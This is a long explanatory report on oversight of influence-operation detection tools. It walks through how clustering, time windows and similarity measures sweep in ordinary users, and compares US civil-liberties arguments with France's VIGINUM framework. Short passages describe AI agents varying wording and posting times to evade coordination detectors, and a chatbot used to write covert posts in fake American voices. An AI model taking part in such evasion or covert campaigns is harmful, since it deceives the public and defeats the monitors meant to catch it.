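# Oversight of AI tools that monitor and counter domestic online speech

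## What influence-operation detection tools do, and to whom

Several democratic governments run or buy software that searches social media for influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them or how many people take part. For example, a foreign ministry is running an influence operation if it argues its case through two hundred invented Americans instead of under its own name. These fake accounts post in the same places as real Americans, often in much the same words, so software that looks for them also processes the lawful posts of ordinary citizens.

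Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Operations in Social Networks*, classified 80 foreign campaigns that targeted elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024. The operators planted a story or theme of their own in 97.5 per cent of the campaigns, flooded the discussion with conflicting or low-quality material in 64 per cent, and harassed opponents in 30 per cent. Such campaigns often involve falsehoods but are not defined by them, since a fake account can post a true statement.

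Social media companies use a narrower concept, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means accounts acting together while misleading others about who they are. Facebook introduced the term in July 2018. It refers to the accounts' conduct, whatever their posts contain. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) commits the company to applying it to campaigns "whether foreign or domestic, state or non-state". Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy applies the term only when false identities are central to the operation and the operators are trying to evade detection or pass as authentic.

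A case from June 2020 shows a limit of the definition. Teenagers on TikTok reserved large numbers of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and left the seats empty. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them, because they used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. Companies also disagree. Google and Twitter treated Spamouflage, a pro-Beijing propaganda network, as an influence or information operation, while Reddit noticed its poor, one-sided posts but found no breach of its rules.

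Monitoring here means collecting and analysing online posts, including public ones. Countering means acting on the findings, for instance by publishing them, rebutting a claim, asking a platform to remove accounts, sending covert messages or taking legal action against a speaker.

### From a burst of posts to a report

Suppose a town will vote on Tuesday on whether to allow a data centre. Over the weekend, 300 accounts post almost the same sentence: "Vote no, because the data centre will drain the river and double our bills." An office abroad controls 40 of these accounts. The other 260 belong to residents who copied the sentence from a neighbourhood group because they agreed with it. Nobody outside the office knows yet that it controls any of the accounts.

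The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. In August 2026 the platform X announced that it had identified 200,000 accounts in suspected Chinese influence operations, about 200 of which had posted against American data centres. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) cited that figure alongside a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their own area. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Clemson University researcher then found that most of the bots had drawn no engagement. Real operators had joined a genuine public argument that was far larger than their campaign.

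The operator of the software does not know which 40 accounts are fake, so it starts by collecting posts using some feature that the fakes share with real users. Mannocci and colleagues list common choices: all users who posted certain keywords, all followers of a given account, or the users who post most or get the most reshares. For the town vote, the obvious filter is the town's name plus "data centre". If that returns 9,000 posts by 4,000 accounts, the database holds the words, names and posting times of 3,960 accounts that the foreign office does not control, including the mayor's and that of a student who made a joke about the river. A filter based on followers would bring in people who never mentioned the vote.

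A February 2025 report by VIGINUM, the French state service that looks for foreign digital interference, describes how the service analyses messages from X, Facebook, Telegram and Threads, along with blogs and fake news sites. A December 2021 decree authorises VIGINUM to process personal data automatically for this purpose, and its remit covers only publicly accessible content.

Researchers can sometimes measure the spread of a planted story without collecting the text of every message. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson, who measured 11 invented Russian stories about the extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. For most of the work they needed only counts of how many messages on X contained "Zelenskyy" and how many contained both "Zelenskyy" and a word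 such as "yacht". They collected the full text of a large sample as a check. On average, the planted story took up about 8 per cent of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared. The technique depends on a distinctive word that hardly anyone had used in that connection before. "River" and "bills" would not work for the town vote, since residents were already writing about both.

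Once it has the posts, the software groups accounts that behave alike. It links two accounts when they do the same thing, such as reposting the same message, sharing the same web address, using the same sequence of hashtags or publishing the same text. Usually they must do so within a time limit. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, linked two accounts if both reposted the same item within a set window, and set the link's strength to the number of different items both had reposted within that window. A standard algorithm then picks out clusters of accounts that are more strongly linked to each other than to the rest.

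The length of the time window determines which accounts end up in the cluster. Panayiotou and colleagues tried windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 datasets from verified operations. Short windows found tightly synchronised accounts but risked missing slower ones. Long windows revealed looser coordination but could also group people who had independently shared something popular. In the town, a ten-second window might find the office's accounts if a script posts for them. A one-day window would add the resident who copied the sentence in the morning and the neighbour who copied it that evening.

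Tools that compare text need a measure of similarity as well as a time window. VIGINUM's tool, D3lta, converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for pairs that lie close together. If the spelling is close too, the pair counts as copying. If the wording differs in the same language, it counts as rewording, and if the languages differ, as translation. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) keeps pairs of texts from the same one-day window that score at least 0.7 for similarity, then filters the results strictly to avoid labelling legitimate users. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) combines signals by building a separate network for each kind of similarity, discarding links that chance could explain, and counting the networks in which a pair of accounts is still linked. Tool operators with access to a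 platform's own records can also look for shared infrastructure, such as a common device or log-in address, but people who study public posts cannot see those records.

The methods described so far compare how accounts behave, while scoring also covers what they post. VIGINUM sorts messages by subject, uses language models to find those that concern France, and runs a classifier that marks accounts on X as likely bots based on which accounts they follow and which follow them. Many commercial products also score the sentiment of each post as positive or negative. Applied to the town, these methods would file the 9,000 posts under water, electricity prices and jobs, and mark each as hostile or friendly to the data centre, creating a record of residents' opinions on a local vote. The 260 who copied the sentence would also be labelled members of a suspicious cluster.

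The next task is attribution, or working out who is behind the cluster. Mannocci and colleagues point out that a coordinated group's actions are typically visible, but the actors can disguise themselves and their intentions, so observers have to infer both. Detection methods therefore start with actions and address who and why afterwards. This order matters legally because VIGINUM may pursue only operations that directly or indirectly involve a foreign state or foreign non-state body, and in a case like the town's, an analyst can apply that test only after the posts are in the database and someone has examined the cluster. Analysts can narrow what they collect by starting from accounts that an earlier investigation tied to a foreign state, but finding out who repeats the material still leads back to residents.

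Sometimes the deciding evidence is never public. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that produced posts against American data centres in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The company judged that the accounts probably originated in China, citing among other signs that the users wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese. A government unit reading only the finished posts would have seen what looked like Americans complaining about data centres.

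Finally, the operator gives the result to someone who can act on it: a platform, a minister, the police or the press. The labels, until then only statistics, can now affect the people behind the accounts. Meta removes the accounts directly involved in an operation and may leave up those of uninvolved people and communities that it drew in. A careful report on the town would name the 40 accounts involved and omit the other 260. An official who receives a list of all 300 has no independent way to tell which accounts belong to which group. A later section covers whether detectors can separate the two groups reliably.

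### What language models change

Older monitoring software mostly matched words. Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*, written during the Biden administration, describes popular tools that looked for key words and phrases and so could confuse a threat with a conversation about a video game. A keyword alert on the town vote would produce a long list of posts that an analyst would have to read. In practice, this limited how many people anyone looked at closely.

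Language models increase the amount of material an analyst can cover. VIGINUM has a chain of programs that transcribes YouTube and TikTok videos, translates the transcripts, summarises each video and groups the videos by subject, so that an analyst can survey a collection without watching it. Some of the models, such as Mistral 7B, are free to download and run on the agency's own servers. VIGINUM warns that a model's answers vary with the wording of the instruction, and that a model sometimes answers in the required format without following the instruction.

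Models also infer opinions that a person has not stated. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models could reliably identify a user's political alignment from posts on online forums, even when the discussions were not explicitly political. A keyword search can find a resident who wrote "vote no", but a model could also sort residents by political alignment when they wrote only about fishing and school runs.

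These tools can also analyse people rather than individual posts. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) presents a system for measuring how exposed someone is through their social media. It scrapes Facebook and LinkedIn, extracts facts, infers further attributes and assembles a profile, which would otherwise require an analyst's judgement. Pseudonyms also protect people less than they used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a model-based agent internet access and the pseudonymous profiles of users of Hacker News, a technology forum. It re-identified users with high precision, achieving what would take a human investigator hours. The time required used to offer some protection, because no agency would spend hours of skilled work on each of 4,000 people who had posted about a data centre.

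However, a model that understands context can discard the video-game conversation, so fewer people come to an analyst's attention over a stray word. It has to process the whole conversation to do so.

Influence operations are also changing in ways that make monitoring more intrusive. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that detectors generally rely on accounts being suspiciously alike. AI agents can vary the wording, slang and posting times of the accounts they control, which makes the activity hard to distinguish from a burst of genuine grassroots organising. If the 40 fake accounts no longer post the same sentence, a detector has to compare meanings, use longer time windows and follow accounts for longer, and each change brings more residents under monitoring. Schroeder and colleagues still prefer detectors that look at coordination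 and provenance, because these don't require anyone to judge which opinions are true.

### Who runs the tools

Operators differ in what they can see and in what they can do to a person. Police forces and security services have the most direct power over individuals. Just Security lists the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and local police departments among the American bodies that analyse online activity. The State Department has collected the social media usernames of visa applicants, a policy that affected about 15 million people a year. Much of this work concerns threats, crime or immigration, not influence operations, but it uses much of the same software.

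Some countries have units dedicated to detecting or countering influence operations. France's VIGINUM, created in July 2021, is part of the government's secretariat for defence and national security. Sweden has a Psychological Defence Agency, and Canada has a Rapid Response Mechanism. Dean Jackson remarked in the interview with Warren and Linvill that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations.

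Contractors sell to governments and companies. Graphika, which lists government and defence among the industries it serves, also publishes research. In *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, its analysts checked viral claims that strikes on a Russian company's data centres had silenced bots in conversations about the German party AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and Reform UK, and found no notable decline.

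Platforms have the best evidence because they hold the account records, and they can remove what they find. Meta reports more than 200 takedowns since 2017, a total that includes cyber espionage and mass-reporting networks as well as covert influence operations. AI companies now report on influence operations too. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes Russian and Iranian campaigns that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. OpenAI's models can also help people build monitoring tools. At least one user among the accounts in its *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), which were of likely Chinese origin, wanted help designing social media monitoring systems.

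University researchers and fact-checkers can publish findings but cannot arrest, deport or remove anyone. Some also use tools with a narrow scope. In VIGINUM's report, the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Lupa describes a system that analyses the statements of 596 federal politicians, chosen by the office they hold.

A state that wants to look into the town's data-centre posts therefore has to settle three matters. The first is purpose, meaning whether it is looking for foreign operators, any deception, or trouble in general, and whether it may later use the posts for something else. The second is targeting, meaning the written tests for whose posts go into the database and what facts an official needs before examining one resident more closely. The third is accountability. The 260 residents will probably never learn that the software put them in a cluster, so someone else must be able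 to find out and object.

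## The case for keeping government out of domestic online speech

One view is that no purpose, including the search for influence operations, justifies a government collecting or sorting the lawful posts of people in its own country. The government could still investigate someone it suspects of a crime. But the town's 9,000 posts about the data centre would never enter a government database, however careful the rules for choosing them.

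In the United States, people on opposite sides of politics defend versions of this view. Civil-liberties organisations hold it mainly because of concerns about police and immigration monitoring. They include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which litigates over constitutional rights; the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University; and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. In *Is the Government Tracking Your Social Media Activity?*, written for the ACLU, Rather and Al (2023) asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to end its social media programmes. Conservatives hold the view mainly because of concerns about government work on disinformation. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, warned the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in May 2023 that federal agencies were using AI to watch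 and censor Americans.

### The argument

In *Censorship Laundering Part II*, conservative testimony to a House subcommittee, Lawkowski (2023) noted that American law lets the government restrict speech for its content in only a few categories, such as incitement to imminent lawless action. Police can pursue those openly, as crimes. A resident who wrongly says that a data centre will drain the river has committed no crime, and neither has a neighbour who repeats it. Lawkowski thinks even false opinions deserve protection, partly because accepted ideas are sometimes wrong and partly because people who cannot voice a belief tend to keep it and become more careful about whom they tell.

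Government monitoring of posts can also discourage speech. Rather and Al point out that a single account can reveal someone's family, friends and political views, and that people who suspect officials are reading may hold back. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

An office that looks for deception has to define it, and critics in both camps expect the definition to broaden. Lawkowski's main example is DHS. In January 2017 the department took responsibility for protecting election infrastructure, including polling places, voting machines and voter databases. By 2019 it counted foreign disinformation among the threats to that infrastructure. By July 2020 it was meeting the Election Integrity Partnership, a research consortium that reported posts by Americans to platforms. Lawkowski was arguing a case against the department, and the sequence doesn't prove that anyone planned it, but in three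 and a half years a mandate to protect election infrastructure had led to work on Americans' posts.

The label can also be wrong. Until May 2021, Facebook restricted claims that Covid-19 was man-made. In 2023 the US Energy Department judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory leak was the most likely origin. Labels don't hurt only conservatives. Just Security reports that Boston police labelled online speech about Muslim religious and cultural practices "extremist" with no evidence of violence.

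The two camps agreed on this point in 2022, when DHS created a Disinformation Governance Board. Two senior House Republicans called it "a political tool to be wielded by the party in control", according to the Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation*. Protect Democracy (2022), EFF and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, welcomed an advisory council's recommendation to drop it. That autumn, the ACLU said the First Amendment forbids the government to decide for the public what is true or false, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *The federal government has no business policing speech* (2022).

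Mistakes would matter less if the people affected could see and contest them. The ACLU had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get documents showing that agencies keep posts by citizens and non-citizens who are not suspected of any crime. *AI For The People* (Shellenberger, 2023) is testimony to Paul's committee by a writer who campaigns against online censorship. He said he emailed about 60 organisations that work on misinformation, many with federal funding, and none agreed to an interview.

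Courts offer little help either. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but judges generally hold that people can't expect privacy in information they have voluntarily shared, even with one trusted friend, as Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ending the Social Media Surveillance Loophole*. By that reasoning, a public post has almost no protection.

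In testimony for the ACLU, Hamadanchy (2026) argued that analysing communications in context used to require human attention, which imposed "natural limits" that AI removes. Memphis police once created a fake Facebook profile to befriend Black Lives Matter activists. Just Security expects generative AI to run such accounts by itself, with enough interests and connections to look real.

Levinson-Waldman thinks judges could have a reason to act now that software can gather a person's whole online life for almost nothing. In 2012 several Supreme Court justices objected to cheap, effortless long-term tracking, and in 2018 the Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records. The same reasoning could apply to this software, but courts have mostly not gone that far, partly because people choose to post, while a phone reports its location automatically.

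The problem is that the state has to process 3,960 other accounts to find the foreign office's 40 invented residents. People can object to that without defending the foreign office.

The civil-liberties groups also doubt that monitoring works. The Brennan Center's *Social Media* (2019) reports "little" evidence that it is effective. DHS lawyers concluded in 2021 that agents searching posts for emerging threats had gathered "information of limited value", and intelligence officials who reviewed the collection of visa applicants' usernames saw "no value" in it for screening. These reviews are weak evidence about tools that detect influence operations, though, because judging whether one applicant is dangerous is a different task from spotting 40 accounts that coordinate their posts.

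### Where the two camps part

Paul's 2023 statement quoted the opening sentence of Rather and Al's article, about the Biden administration's growing use of tools that monitor social media. Two sentences later, Rather and Al wrote that some of the most troubling programmes continuously watch non-citizens to decide who may live, study or stay in the country. Paul did not quote that passage or mention immigrants. His concern was about Americans, though not only conservatives, since his examples included DHS tracking Black Lives Matter protesters.

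Non-citizens are central to the civil-liberties version of this case. EFF's *Social Media Surveillance* describes a Trump administration programme, created in 2025, that uses AI to monitor the lawful speech of visa holders and permanent residents. Rather and Al describe the earlier case of Ismail Ajjawi, a 17-year-old Palestinian on his way to Harvard in August 2019. Border officers questioned him for hours about his politics, religion and friends' posts, then cancelled his visa. He was eventually able to start his studies.

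An exception for immigration enforcement would be hard to keep small. A post does not reveal its author's citizenship, and some of an applicant's friends are probably citizens. Hamadanchy also expects tools that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses on one group to spread to other federal agencies.

The camps also want to forbid different acts. Lawkowski would bar DHS and the FBI from activities that restrict misinformation and disinformation. The Senate Commerce Committee has recommended that Congress stop officials from influencing how platforms moderate lawful speech, and make agencies more open about their contacts with platforms. Under either rule, an agency could keep the town's 9,000 posts as long as it did not try to get any taken down. Rather and Al's remedy would end the collection of posts.

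### A ban on scoring whole populations

A narrower proposal covers only sentiment analysis, the scoring of posts as positive or negative. *Stop the Chill* (2026), published in October by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to ban any law enforcement agency with federal funding from buying or using AI tools for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech. The ban would reach many state and local police forces because they receive federal money.

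The group compares population-wide scoring to a dragnet because it starts with everybody and picks out viewpoints. A detective who follows a suspect's public posts is already investigating a particular person for a suspected act.

The case for keeping government out draws on examples from administrations of both parties. In March 2021, a Postal Service unit used AI tools to follow mostly right-wing posts on Parler and Telegram about protests against lockdowns and 5G. In 2025, ICE sought contractors to monitor "social media sentiment".

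In the town, the ban would stop a sheriff's department with a federal grant from buying software that sorts 4,000 accounts into supporters and opponents of the data centre. The department could still read the posts of someone it suspected of threatening the mayor. Software that links accounts by copied text or shared timing would also remain legal, because it works without classifying posts as friendly or hostile. Someone who supports detecting influence operations could therefore accept the ban.

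A ban would need careful wording. Inferring residents' politics from their posts about fishing is not strictly sentiment analysis, though it reveals more. Congress would have to decide whether the 4,000 accounts that mentioned one town count as a whole population. A ban that applies to law enforcement agencies might also miss consular officers, although one of the group's examples is the State Department's use of AI to check student-visa holders' posts.

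### Detection by platforms and researchers

If the state does not look for influence operations, someone else has to. Free-speech groups such as the Knight Institute defend independent researchers, who collect data from platforms, document disinformation and check how companies enforce their rules. The data-centre campaigns support this division of labour, since companies found the accounts and a university researcher checked the reach of those on X. A mistake about the 260 residents would also harm them less if a company or university made it than if a police force did.

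Shellenberger opposes a bill that would give government-certified researchers access to platform data, because he expects them to use it to privately demand that platforms remove posts. He wants Congress to require platforms to let users choose their own filters in return for the platforms' legal protection over what users post. Lawkowski sees partnerships like the Election Integrity Partnership as a way for officials to do indirectly what the First Amendment forbids. Researchers would probably have to do without both government money and government referrals to satisfy these critics.

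Outside researchers depend on the platforms, too, because a company can cut off the data it shares. They also need a government that won't interfere with their work, and since 2025 that has been in doubt.

### The visa policy of 2025–2026

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in," the censorship of protected expression in the United States, and on their immediate families. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Says State Department Memo Confirms Unbounded Scope* quotes that wording from a department memo. In December a cable told consular officers to search applicants' work histories, social media profiles and media appearances for involvement in fact-checking, content moderation, work against misinformation, or trust and safety, the platforms' term for protecting users from abuse. Officers who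 discovered such work were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible.

The department then sanctioned five people, according to PolitiFact. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and the others led organisations that work on online hate or disinformation. One of those leaders, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so people already living in the country could now face deportation under the policy.

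In March 2026 the Knight Institute and Protect Democracy sued on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include academics, journalists and research organisations. In his 14 July ruling, which the technology-policy site Techdirt excerpted at length, Chief Judge James Boasberg described one member who had stopped travelling abroad, missed the coalition's 2025 meeting in Berlin and moved to a behind-the-scenes role for fear of detention. Emma Briant, a British scholar at Notre Dame, had begun to censor her own writing and to weigh even domestic speaking invitations against the risk of deportation. Boasberg let the coalition sue in its own name because members' fear had damaged its reports and meetings.

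Boasberg concluded that the policy probably violates the First Amendment because it punishes one side of a public debate, the side that wants platforms to moderate more. The State Department publicly justified its sanctions by citing, among other things, a report on hate speech, a broadcast interview and a petition for researchers' access to platform data. The government argued that it was protecting Americans from coercion by foreign officials. The judge accepted, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, that the government may have a legitimate interest in excluding officials who censor Americans, but the policy reached far beyond them.

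The order suspends the policy while the case continues. In November the court granted the coalition's request to confirm that the stay also covers a disputed paragraph, according to the docket in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

The episode strongly supports the claim that labels follow the politics of the day. Officials once worried about "disinformation", and their successors searched people's profiles for signs of "censorship". The episode also weakens the case for the proposed alternative, detection by independent researchers, because that work depends on the researchers' own security and many of them are not American citizens. A preliminary ruling gives them some protection, but a higher court could reverse it.

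### If foreign campaigns go unanswered

The main objection to abolition is that covert foreign campaigns would go unanswered. Platforms act when it suits them, and researchers publish when they have funding and data. If both miss the office abroad running the campaign, the town votes without knowing that 40 of its loudest opponents are not real people.

Lawkowski accepts that false information can do serious harm, up to starting wars. He argues that the government should publish its own views and evidence, and prosecute actual crimes through ordinary law enforcement, with oversight by the courts. Shellenberger thinks the threat is overblown. He notes that people made similar predictions about the printing press, radio and television, and he has confidence in tools that reveal altered images and video. His testimony, from September 2023, deals mostly with deepfakes. A tool that detects doctored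 video would not expose a fake resident who writes ordinary sentences about water bills.

Lawkowski's answer also has a gap, since a government can publish only evidence that it has. It could learn of the office without reading residents' posts, through a platform, a researcher or intelligence work directed at the office itself. But that intelligence work could still collect residents' messages. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including messages that Americans send them. Hamadanchy told members of Congress that intelligence officials still refuse to disclose how many Americans this affects.

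People who hold this view can accept that some campaigns will go undetected. Hamadanchy argues for restraint because each administration inherits the surveillance powers of the last and will probably expand them, so a party that builds a monitoring office must expect its opponents to run it. The harm from undetected campaigns is harder to estimate, since some, like the data-centre bots, attract almost no attention, while others, like the invented stories about Zelenskyy, attract more.

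## The case for a foreign-only service with published criteria

France lets the state look for covert campaigns, but under a published rule. Supporters of this approach, like those who want the state to stay out, fear that an office looking for deception will end up ruling on what is true and watching citizens argue with one another. They think a legal text can address both fears, and that a state may detect influence operations as long as a public text confines it to foreign actors and to how a message is spread, regardless of its content.

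The working model is VIGINUM, which the European affairs think tank Confrontations Europe (2024) describes as unusual in both its field and its legal framework. Two officials answer for it in parliament. Nicolas Roche heads its parent body, the secretariat-general for defence and national security, and Marc-Antoine Brillant runs the service.

Roche told the National Assembly's defence committee on 25 March 2026 that VIGINUM is not a "ministry of truth" and focuses less on content than on the infrastructure behind a campaign (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 40*, 2026). He said that arguments between French people online matter politically but are not the core business of defence and national security officials. A month later, he told the foreign affairs and culture committees that VIGINUM's foreign-only remit guards against mass surveillance of what the French say to each other (Assemblée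 nationale, *Compte rendu n° 58*, 2026).

### The four criteria

French law calls VIGINUM's target "foreign digital interference". The founding decree sets four criteria for it, and a campaign has to meet all of them:

- A foreign actor, whether a state or not, takes part directly or indirectly.
- The content is manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
- Someone spreads it deliberately and on a massive scale by artificial or automated means, such as fake accounts.
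- The activity is liable to harm the nation's fundamental interests. The penal code lists these, and they include independence, territory, security, the republican form of government, and the means of defence and diplomacy.

The definition requires a foreign actor. This is a foreign link test, a rule that allows monitoring only where a foreign state or group is behind the activity. A French party that ran its own network of fake accounts would fall outside the definition. So would a foreign bot network that advertised running shoes, because it poses no threat to the nation. A foreign politician who posts falsehoods to millions of followers under their own name would also fall outside it, because the audience is real.

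In April Roche applied that last argument to the American MAGA movement. He said that someone with 60 million followers has no need to hide, so the movement engages in fairly little interference and mostly in ordinary propaganda. In March he had told the defence committee that non-state actors from the same movement were persistently running interference operations in France. Both statements could be true of different accounts, but within five weeks he gave deputies two quite different impressions of the movement, and whether VIGINUM may pursue someone depends on which label applies.

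### Why technique counts for more than truth

Roche told the defence committee that content is a criterion, but not a major one. In his view, the two essential criteria are artificial amplification and the threat to fundamental interests.

Brillant gave a practical reason for ranking content low. He told deputies that only about 20 per cent of the operations VIGINUM sees invent something false, and the rest exploit true material. A service that looked mainly for falsehoods would miss most campaigns, and its staff would spend their time ruling on claims that citizens are entitled to argue about.

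In a case from the 2026 municipal elections, VIGINUM helped get fake news sites suspended without anyone having to judge whether their stories were true or their criticism fair. Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that VIGINUM knows well, used fake local news sites from the network of John Mark Dougan, an American who has taken refuge in Russia. Dougan had set up nearly 120 of them in France since the previous summer. Most of the articles were harmless local items, which made it easy to slip in criticism of the government or a mayor. VIGINUM reported the sites with French addresses to AFNIC, which manages .fr domain names, and AFNIC asked the supposed owners to confirm their identity. In 99 per cent of cases nobody replied, and AFNIC suspended the sites.

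Analysts cannot always separate technique from truth. Brillant counts out-of-context videos among the techniques of covert distribution, along with fake accounts and fake websites. An analyst can often show that an account is fake from its behaviour. But to show that a genuine video is out of context, the analyst has to decide what the proper context is, which is a judgement about content.

A French election law of 2018 also uses the words "manifestly inaccurate or misleading", and the Constitutional Council has interpreted them narrowly. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026) summarises that ruling as covering factual claims that can be objectively shown to be false, but not opinions, parody, partial inaccuracies or simple exaggeration. True material used misleadingly would often fall outside that definition. If 80 per cent of the operations that VIGINUM detects rely on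 such material, the service must be reading "misleading" more loosely than the Council does. That may be defensible, because a court order under the 2018 law takes content down and a detection does not. But the content criterion then excludes few operations, so the limits on the service depend mainly on the other three criteria.

The threat to fundamental interests, one of the two criteria that Roche considers essential, can also be interpreted broadly. The definition requires only that an activity be liable to cause harm, so an operation can qualify even if hardly anyone sees it. In early 2026 VIGINUM identified, for the first time, an interference operation run for profit. It traced the fake accounts to a private company that apparently wanted advertising revenue from heated arguments. If such an operation can threaten the nation's fundamental interests, the criterion excludes less than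 its wording suggests.

### Limits on the service

The French model also limits VIGINUM to open sources. It is not an intelligence service, and the legal provisions on intelligence techniques do not cover it. Its work stops at characterising an operation, which Brillant described as gathering and analysing clues. Other services with a specific mandate, including the intelligence services, must prove who was responsible.

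The restriction to open sources protects private messages but does little for someone whose post is public. The foreign link test comes too late to fill that gap, as it did in the town with the data-centre vote. Brillant told deputies that his staff follow technical traces from one piece of data to the next until they reach the account or site that first spread the material. This can take six hours if the traces match an operator they already know, but a new operator sometimes takes two and a half months. During that time the service may be holding posts by people with no foreign connection, because it does not yet know who has one. The foreign-only rule therefore restricts what VIGINUM may pursue much more than what it may collect.

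It is also not entirely clear how VIGINUM collects its data. Brillant told the deputies that platforms do not open their data interfaces to the service, except for TikTok and Google's YouTube, which have given access on the advertising side. For the rest, he said the service does "something else", but did not tell them what.

Two bodies oversee the work. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, gives its opinion on the decrees that govern VIGINUM and can check on the service. An ethics and scientific committee reports publicly on its activities. At the April hearing, Roche spoke at length about the committee's powers but cited no recommendation it had made and no practice VIGINUM had changed as a result, and no deputy asked for an example. The omission is awkward for supporters of the model because the government has just made the committee the main counterweight to a wider collection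 power.

### The February 2026 decree

The government granted that wider power in a new decree, published in the official gazette on 12 February 2026. The decree merged two from 2021 and followed favourable opinions from the CNIL and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises the government on draft laws. According to Roche, the foundations of the model stayed the same, but three other things changed.

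First, the new decree lets VIGINUM collect data from platforms of any size. Until February, it could collect data only from platforms with more than five million unique visitors a month. (Roche once told the defence committee that the figure was per day, but he said per month later in the same speech and again in April.) Roche explained that some operations begin on very small platforms, so the service has to look there to catch them early.

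The government also extended how long VIGINUM may keep data. Roche called the extension slight and gave the deputies no figure. He justified it by saying that the operators build networks of bots, chains of anonymising relays and fake websites to last for years.

In return, the ethics and scientific committee now supervises VIGINUM's day-to-day work, including collection, and publishes an opinion on the service's annual activity report.

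Critics of such services would call this mission creep, the gradual extension of a power to purposes or people beyond the original ones. VIGINUM still looks for foreign operators, but its reach now includes users of small forums, who were outside it for more than four years. Roche described these platforms as much more confidential and closed, which is hard to reconcile with a service that works only from open sources. People who join a small forum are usually not addressing the whole country, even if the page is technically public.

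His reason for the change is plausible, because an operator who knows about a threshold can stay below it. But he did not say how many operations VIGINUM had missed or caught late because of the rule, and the decree could have made a narrower change, letting analysts onto a small platform only when a technical trace from a known operator led there. The case for longer retention has a similar weakness. The durability of a bot network is a good reason to keep records of the network, but not the posts of people who repeated what the bots wrote.

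To its credit, the French government changed the rules in a published text, after two outside bodies had examined them, and its officials explained the change to parliament. The decree therefore looks more like an adaptation than quiet drift, though the government has not yet produced the evidence for it. But the government can amend a decree without a vote in parliament, so the limits that the model depends on will hold only as far as the opinions of the CNIL and the Conseil d'État restrain it.

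### The other 85

Beaune and Loiseau (2026), in *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen*, credit VIGINUM with documenting 259 "manipulative phenomena" since 2021, 174 of them linked to foreign interference. They do not explain the other 85, about a third of the total. Clément Beaune is the French government's high commissioner for strategy and planning, and Nathalie Loiseau chairs the European Parliament's committee on defending democracy.

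Some of the 85 may be foreign campaigns whose origin VIGINUM suspected but could not establish. Others may be commercial spam or the work of French people running fake accounts for a French cause. A few might be genuine citizens who shared a slogan and looked coordinated to an analyst. If any of the 85 were French, VIGINUM had to collect and study posts by people in France before it could learn that it had no authority to pursue them.

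The number is also somewhat reassuring. An office that wanted to expand its remit would be tempted to find foreign involvement everywhere, but on these figures VIGINUM found none in a third of its cases.

What happened to the data matters more than the label. A rule requiring the service to delete the posts as soon as it ruled out a foreign link would make the original collection much easier to defend. Neither Roche nor Brillant mentioned such a rule in April, when they explained to deputies why VIGINUM should keep data for longer.

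The totals are also hard to reconcile. Brillant told the same hearing that VIGINUM had detected around 300 foreign interference operations in 2024, far more than the 174 that Beaune and Loiseau report for the whole period since 2021. This is probably because a "phenomenon" can contain many operations. A May 2025 report attributed 77 operations to Storm-1516, and the count was more than 160 by April 2026. But nobody at the hearing explained the difference, and without a fixed unit a deputy cannot work out what share of VIGINUM's investigations turn out to involve people outside its remit. VIGINUM could answer the question by publishing a yearly count of investigations opened, investigations closed for lack of a foreign link, and accounts still in the database, without revealing anything to an operator.

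### The municipal elections of March 2026

The French municipal elections of 15 and 22 March 2026 tested the model under pressure. Roche chaired a network that brought VIGINUM together with the interior ministry, the broadcasting and online regulator, the campaign-finance commission and the ethics committee. Every Friday it published a bulletin on what VIGINUM had detected, even when VIGINUM had detected nothing. IRIS (2026), a French institute for international relations, notes that the final report followed in June.

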